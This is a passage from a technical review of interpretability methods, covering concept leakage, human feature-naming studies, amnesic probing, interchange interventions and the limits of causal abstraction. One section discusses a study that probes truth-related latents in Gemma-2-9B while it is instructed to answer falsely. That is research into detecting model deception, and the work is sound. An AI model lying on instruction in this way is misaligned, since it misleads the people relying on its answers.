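But treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which a local biopsy's concepts don't record. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that such a network can learn to store clues about the spread in the number for tumour grade, a problem called concept leakage. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites those clues, so the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade. Marconato and colleagues give the simpler example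 of a "red" feature that is also active on a few blue objects. The network's explanation for a decision about a blue object could then be that the object is red.

Labelling every named concept doesn't prevent leakage. In 2022, Marconato and colleagues trained a concept-bottleneck model on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes, with full labels for shape, size and rotation. In the training images, every shape was near the centre. They then varied the position and tested whether a linear classifier could use the features to tell if a shape was close to one corner. Features that encode only shape, size and rotation should do no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, but the classifier reached 90%.

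Position hardly varied in training, so the network did not learn to ignore it, and no test on similar images could have revealed the problem. The researchers' own design, the GlanceNet, had better linear DCI scores than the ordinary model in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the position test it leaked even more, at 98%, without an added step that rejects unfamiliar images. With that step, leakage was negligible, but only because the network gave random answers for rejected images; its features still separated the shapes near the corner from the others.

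### Leakage as extra predictive likelihood

Marconato and colleagues later gave a general definition. Let $u$ stand for the factors that the features $z$ should not reflect, such as position, and let $y$ be a label that depends only on $u$. Someone varies $u$ by intervention, so that it is independent of the named concepts. Leakage is the difference between the best average log-likelihood with the features and without them:

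$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(y)].$$

For a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time, the best prediction without the features has an average log-likelihood of −1 bit. If the features allow predictions that are right 90% of the time, each made with 90% confidence, the average rises to −0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

The authors prove that leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information:

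$$I(z; y) \le \Lambda \le I(u; y).$$

They also prove that features containing no information about $u$ have zero leakage. These results hold, but the paper goes on to claim the converse, that zero leakage means the features contain no information about $u$. That argument relies on the inequality $I(z;y) \ge I(z;u)$, which is the wrong way round. The label $y$ is connected to the features only through $u$, so the data-processing inequality gives

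$$I(z; y) \le I(z; u).$$

The published version contains the same step. A counterexample is a "shape" feature that also records whether the shape is in the top or bottom half of the image. If the label is "left half or right half" and shapes appear equally often in all four quarters, the feature doesn't help predict the label, so leakage is zero even though the feature contains 1 bit of information about position. Finding leakage therefore proves that a feature is impure, but finding none with one label is only weak evidence that it is pure. A label that records the exact position would detect any leaked information about position, but not about other factors.

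### Measures that compare leaked and legitimate information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Concept accuracy is evidence only of sufficiency. A test of whether a feature is minimal has to allow for information the feature legitimately contains, since even a feature that captures service perfectly also helps to predict whether customers were satisfied.

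Parisini and colleagues do this by subtracting the information in the true concept. For a learned concept $\hat c_i$, a true concept $c_i$ and a final label $y$, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In an invented example, customers are satisfied if the service or the food was good, and all four combinations are equally common.

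| Service | Food | Satisfied | Learned "service" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the feature has a concept accuracy of 100%. Knowing the true verdict on service removes 38% of the uncertainty about satisfaction, but knowing the feature's value removes all of it, because 0.1 means "dissatisfied" and 0.3 means "satisfied". The leakage is the difference, 0.62. A related score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two learned concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do.

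In one of their experiments, two networks trained on images of coloured 3D shapes both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final label. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a human supervisor might. One network was as accurate as a classifier trained on the true concepts. The other, which had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept labels, was 67 percentage points less accurate than that classifier and had higher values for both leakage scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but didn't remove it.

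These scores, too, can miss mixed features. If the final label depends only on service, the mixed feature $T + 0.5N$ predicts it exactly as well as the true verdict does, so concepts-task leakage is zero. Interconcept leakage detects the mixture if the network also has a food feature, but neither score detects it if food isn't on the list of concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how well learned and true concepts predict the final label, starting with the concepts least correlated with it. In its example, a network stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate how much unintended information the features contain, and find that the stability of the estimate depends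 on the type of classifier they use.

Low leakage can also mean that a network barely uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept-bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs that give each concept a richer representation scored 0.098 and 0.108. A design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts scored lowest, at 0.002. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats routes that bypass the concepts as another source of leakage. On that view, the last design's low score is no reason to trust its explanations.

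### Asking people to predict activations

A score based on labels can't establish that people understand a feature. The most common test of this is a forced choice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw reference images for a unit in an image network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In some trials the references were real photographs, and in others they were synthetic images generated to maximize the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether participants could predict the effect of an intervention. They saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different region covered, and judged which covering would reduce the unit's activation less.

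According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), both studies found that real photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, though people in the first study did better than chance even with synthetic images. But the first study's test was easy, because one of the two new photographs produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. People may be able to tell such extremes apart with only a vague or partly wrong idea of what the unit responds to. For example, someone who thinks a neuron that detects pets detects animals would still correctly choose a dog over a teapot.

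People can also succeed without knowing what activates the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) showed participants two sets of nine reference images, one for high activations and one for low, and asked which set a new image fitted better. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that some of these trials are trivial. In one, the images with low activations make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so participants can rule out the corn picture, even though it is hard to say what the images with high activations have in common. The researchers designed a control in which uninformative images replace those with high activations. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, people would then be right half the time.

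None of these tests requires participants to name a concept. The instructions in *Scale Alone* deliberately let participants match images without knowing what the task was about. The experiment can therefore show that a unit's strongest images look alike to people, which is necessary for naming the unit, but it can't show that any particular name is correct. Ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of latents and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each one was interpretable. A student who confidently saw "animals" in the top images of a neuron for pets would answer "yes", even though that name is too broad.

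*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing name transfer with people. The experiment began with 21 participants and two latents from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one for bare tree branches and one for water. Participants studied five strongly activating images with the activation marked on each patch, and wrote down the concept. They then predicted low, medium or high activation for 16 patches in each of ten more images. The task took 25 minutes on average for two latents, which may be why researchers often use a language model instead. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6-Terra received images or a written description of a latent and predicted which of two images would activate it more, for 5,000 pairs in each setting.

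Even the experiment on branches and water doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because participants could base their predictions on the examples they had seen. Half of the ten further images were top-activating and half random, a mixture that made correlation fail one of the sanity checks. A stricter test would give the name to someone who has seen no examples and include pairs of inputs that differ only in a nuisance attribute. For example, a person told that a feature means "good service" would predict the same activation for two reviews that differ only in their verdict on the food. For the mixed feature, that prediction would be wrong.

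### Names that depend on the examples

The name people give a feature can also depend on which collection of text the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have a different and equally convincing one. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection.

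Testing on held-out data from the same collection does not protect against this illusion. Suppose a neuron responds both to recipes and to lists of chemical ingredients. In a collection of cookery articles, the name "recipes" would score well on every measure, however many participants took part. Testing on a second collection that included lists of chemical ingredients would show that the name is too narrow.

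A neuron with two apparent themes may respond to one coherent concept. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether a neuron seems to respond to several concepts depends on human vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activate it can itself count as a concept. If no word covers "lists of substances with quantities", a feature that responds consistently to such lists will overlap little with any label the researcher has. Its low score means that no available label fits, and doesn't show that the feature is meaningless.

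### Whose concept a label represents

All these scores treat the human concept as fixed, but people differ in what they mean by a word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge how similar things were and what properties those things had, then estimated how many versions of each concept existed in the population. They found at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns. Participants overestimated how many other people shared their version.

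Marconato and colleagues cite this study to support their view that small mismatches do little harm. But if people don't notice that they disagree about a word, someone who reads a feature's name may not notice that the annotators meant something else by it.

Combining several annotators' labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three people judge whether three reviews are positive.

| Review | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority |
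|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A feature that matches the majority label has a concept accuracy of 100%, but it disagrees with each person on one review in three. Its accuracy against Ana's labels alone is therefore 67%, and a feature that matched her judgements perfectly would also score 67% against the majority.

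## Interventions that test whether the network uses a feature

A feature can match every annotator's labels even if nothing later in the network depends on it. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers change the activations during a run and check how this affects the output. They can remove information about a concept from the activations, or replace it with the corresponding part of the activations from another input.

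### Removing everything a linear probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted concepts from the activations of the language model BERT. They used the method that Kumar and colleagues later tested, removing the directions of one linear probe after another until no new probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so before any deletion it was right 94% of the time.

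Deleting hundreds of directions will damage almost any network, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
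| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions, so its output layer apparently doesn't use the information to make them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. Across the six concepts tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much harm deletion did. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is good, because deleting random dimensions did much less harm. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 at random was nearly as harmful.

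The result for phrases also depends on the test. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, BERT was right 57.7% of the time before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random deletions.

Deleting a concept can also remove properties that correlate with it, as Kumar and colleagues showed. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the correct labels for the deleted concept and retrained it. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing that concept was enough to explain the drop. With dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed something else.

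### Removing a single direction

Many studies delete only one direction. If $w$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, the altered activations are

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) alters activations along a probe's main direction and treats the effect as evidence that the direction is causally necessary. It passes the altered activations only through the output layer, so the test can't detect whether the network uses the direction anywhere else.

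Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting one direction can't show whether a network needs the information encoded along it, because the information is usually still there. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second copy. The network's output gets worse if later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, but $y$ is still present in both cases.

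Jiang trained small networks of five designs on three tasks: tracking how deeply brackets are nested, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), and tracking the result of repeatedly reordering three objects. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

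On the bracket task, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy after the deletion, although the new probes did as well as the old ones. On the other two tasks they lost at most 4.9%, which researchers would usually take to mean that the networks didn't use the information. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to 100 of the 128. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, this removed 78–98% of the network's accuracy above guessing. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. The networks did depend on what the probes had found, and the small effect of the first deletion on those two tasks was misleading.

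Even the longer deletion removes only what linear probes can find. In one parity run, deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.4%, near the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. It may have kept the information in a nonlinear form. In larger language models fine-tuned on these tasks, probe accuracy fell to the level of guessing before the limit in only 4 of 16 runs, so the deletion was often incomplete.

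Probe accuracy also poorly predicts where a deletion will do the most damage. For Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the most accurate probe (98.8%) was at layer 11, but deleting a single direction did the most damage at layer 7. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch between accuracy and effect for a direction that affects whether a model begins its answer with a refusal. A probe fitted to the same activations before a rescaling step was equally accurate, but its direction had half the effect. Pushing the activations along a direction for correct answers had no comparable effect.

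### Swapping a value between two inputs

A deletion can show that a network needs some information, but not that the network uses it as the value of a particular concept. An interchange intervention tests this more directly. Researchers write down an algorithm the network might follow, with named intermediate steps. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold the result of one step from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

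The task with two pairs of items that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees provides an example. Written as $(a = b) = (c = d)$, it is called the equality task. In the small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for it, the units $h_1 = \max(0, a-b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, b-a)$ compare the first pair, and two more units compare the second pair in the same way. With inputs of 0 or 1, the sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and $q$ is the corresponding sum for the second pair. The later layers compute

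$$y = \max\big(0,\ |p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big),$$

and the answer is "yes" if $y = 0$. (The paper prints the weight as +0.99, which would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.) The obvious algorithm compares $B_1$, whether $a = b$, with $B_2$, whether $c = d$. To test whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold $B_1$:

1. Run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so $p = q = 0$, $y = 0$ and the answer is "yes".
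2. Run it on (1, 0, 0, 1). Both pairs differ, so $p = q = 1$. The formula gives $\max(0, -1.98) = 0$, and the answer is again "yes".
3. Run it on (1, 1, 0, 0) once more, but set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to their values from the other run, 1 and 0. Now $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so $y = 0.01$ and the answer is "no".

The algorithm also predicts "no", because $B_1$ is now "different" and $B_2$ is still "same". This is good evidence for the match, since neither input produces "no" by itself.

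Trained networks rarely keep each step in its own units. Suppose another network stores $p$ and $q$ after a rotation, as

$$u = 0.8p + 0.6q, \qquad v = -0.6p + 0.8q,$$

and its later layers undo the rotation. The two runs then give (0, 0) and (1.4, 0.2). Copying $u$ alone produces (1.4, 0), which the later layers convert to $p = 1.12$ and $q = 0.84$. The answer stays "yes", so the test fails. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, copies $p$, and rotates back, the activations become (0.8, −0.6). The later layers recover $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and the answer is "no".

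Researchers don't know the right rotation in advance, so they train one. In a method called distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts an invertible map $\varphi$ until swaps in the transformed activations produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with some entries taken from}\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Interchange accuracy is the share of held-out swaps where the output matches the prediction. The map is trained to produce the same matches that researchers later count as evidence, so a flexible enough map might produce them even if the network doesn't use the feature.

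### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\varphi$ to be linear. If $\varphi$ may be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
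- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore how computers round numbers.

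The proof amounts to building a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the activations identify the input. Because a single real number can hold unlimited detail, the map can recode the activations as a new list in which each entry identifies the input by itself. After a swap, some entries identify one input and the rest identify another, which never happens in an ordinary run. The map can therefore convert this mixture into any unused activations, and the proof chooses ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts. In the equality example, a mixture of codes for (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) would become activations that make the network output "no". The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the chosen activations into an answer. Similarly, in Putnam's rock example, the computation comes entirely from how the states are defined.

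Geiger and colleagues describe a simpler case, a circuit for the equality task that computes $D_1$, whether $a = b$, and then computes the final answer $D_2$ directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit compares $c$ with $d$ alone. But $c = d$ exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so one can recode the circuit as having a step for "$c = d$". This recoding needs a nonlinear map because whether two yes-or-no values agree is not a linear function of them.

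### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily training finds such maps. They trained small three-layer networks on the equality task, with each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ represented by a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy for the obvious algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, as in earlier work. With nonlinear maps, which were small neural networks, it was close to perfect in every layer. The layer in which a variable seems to be located therefore depends on the kind of map.

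They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in the best of five attempts, although these networks had learned nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to them, since they don't solve the task.

A map can exist and still be hard to find. One algorithm in the study copies $a$ and does all the comparing afterwards, and no map did much better than 50% on it. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training examples. The authors think their maps were too small for the complicated function that the theorem describes.

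The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete texts about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, that end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is the other person. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate step records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights at every size. They also matched it, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

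The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A large nonlinear map had near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did, and their accuracy was near perfect only when training was complete. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal justification. They also note that a linear map's interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task too.

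Another experiment gives more direct evidence for linear maps. The task concerned three pairs of items, and two algorithms always give the same answer to it:

- **Algorithm 1:** check whether the first and second pairs both match, check whether the second and third both match, and answer "yes" if either is true.
- **Algorithm 2:** check whether the second pair matches, check whether the first or third does, and answer "yes" if both are true.

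The researchers trained some networks to follow one algorithm and some to follow the other. In the layer where they had trained the steps, linear maps had an interchange accuracy of about 100% for the algorithm the network was trained to follow and only 65–75% for the other. With nonlinear maps the difference almost disappeared. But the training had put each step into its own group of units, which suits linear maps. The experiment shows that linear maps can identify the right algorithm when the network encodes it linearly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such encodings.

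Testing on new names can also expose a map that does the computation itself. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in the data used to train the map and the data used to test it. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the model with random weights, evidently because they had relied on looking up familiar names. On the trained model, the nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and the linear ones did reasonably well. This supports the view of Geiger and colleagues that a good mapping should help predict behaviour on new inputs, and it lets researchers test nonlinear maps instead of ruling them out.

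### Effects through a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

Such a swap changes the output as intended only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. The researchers point out that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of $v$.

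Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, $z_1$, is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, but no later layer uses it. The second, $z_2$, is 0 for every ordinary text, though a later layer would write something favourable if it rose. Take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, a critical text with activations (−1, 0) and a favourable one with (1, 0). The difference along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the swap gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

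Now $z_2$ is 1, and the network writes praise. A probe along $v$ would also classify every text correctly. The direction therefore predicts and controls sentiment, but the network doesn't use $z_1$, and $z_2$ varies only when someone intervenes.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in the hidden layers of a transformer's nonlinear blocks. These layers have many more units than the vector they add their result to, so many directions in them have no effect. In a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, distributed alignment search found a direction in such a layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues also found another direction for the position of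 the names that did pass further tests of its role in the computation. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps, but agree that the examples have moved the field forward.

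This effect matters for naming, whatever it is called, because a name can fit one activation while the change in output comes from another. In the two-activation example, the name "sentiment" fits $z_1$, but the change in output comes from $z_2$. Where a single known matrix carries a layer's activations forward, researchers can check for this by splitting $v$ into the part that the matrix passes on and the part that it maps to zero, then swapping only the first part. In the example, this swap leaves the output unchanged because $z_2$ is 0 for both texts.

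### The latents behind a truth probe

A direction with a real effect may combine many smaller features, only some of which the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this for the truth probe of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong "True" or "False" answers to factual questions, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 latents.

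If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's output is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The simplest way to find the latents behind the probe is to rank them by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a latent's direction agrees with the probe's. A second ranking ordered the latents by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But 88 of the 100 latents closest to the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's choice was most sensitive.

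Deleting the 16 latents closest to the probe's direction changed the model's answer in 6.1% of cases. The researchers also chose 16 latents by how much they contributed to the probe's output, which takes their activations into account. Deleting these changed 17.6% of the answers. The difference makes sense because a latent closely aligned with the probe contributes little if it is rarely or only weakly active. For example, a latent with $w \cdot d = 0.9$ and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with $w \cdot d = 0.3$ and an activation of 10 adds 3.

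Latents that ranked highly on both lists also had larger effects than those close only to the probe. In one comparison, deleting them changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of probe-only latents and 1% for random ones. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers selected the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the deletions changed 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% of answers, respectively. The result for latents chosen by their contribution to the probe is more informative, because that choice didn't use the model's answers.

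The 16 shared latents clearly affect the model's answers, but it is uncertain whether "truth" is the right name for them. In 800 cases, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the latents carrying the probe's truth signal, so that removing them takes away evidence for "True". But the model had instructions to lie. If it lied by working out the truth and reversing it, removing evidence that a statement was true should have produced more "True" answers. The results fit at least as well with latents that represent "the answer will be 'True'". The model followed its instructions inconsistently, with 40% of its answers still correct, so these data don't settle which interpretation is right.

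### Using a correlate of the concept

Testing whether the network uses a feature can rule out some names for it. If a feature has no effect on anything later in the network, as seems to be the case for phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, it can't explain the output, however well it matches a concept. But these tests can't distinguish between two concepts that would have the same effect in every test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that researchers can establish that a representation has a causal effect without knowing what it means.

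Suppose a network recommends a restaurant whenever the mixed score $T + 0.5N$ is above 0.75, where $T$ stands for service and $N$ for food. A researcher proposes that the network follows the algorithm "work out whether the service was good, and recommend the restaurant if it was". To test this, the researcher copies the score from the network's run on one review into its run on another.

| Service in the source review | Food in the source review | Score copied | Network recommends | Algorithm predicts |
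|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | No | No |
| Bad | Good | 0.5 | No | No |
| Good | Bad | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Good | Good | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

Interchange accuracy is 100%, and the map is as simple as possible, but the feature still contains the verdict on food. Calling it "service" does no harm for this one decision, because 0 and 0.5 fall on the same side of the cut-off. If the network also predicted a star rating that rose with the score, replacing 0 with 0.5 would raise the rating even though the service was equally bad. A swap between reviews that differ only in food would then reveal the mixture.

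The name can also be completely wrong. Suppose a network recommends restaurants for their food alone, and food and service always agree in the available reviews. A probe for "service" will succeed, and deleting what it finds will reduce the recommendations to guesses. Deleting random directions may do nothing, and giving the network the service labels will restore the recommendations. Swapping the feature between reviews will always produce the recommendation that an algorithm based on service predicts. All of these results would be the same if the network used service.
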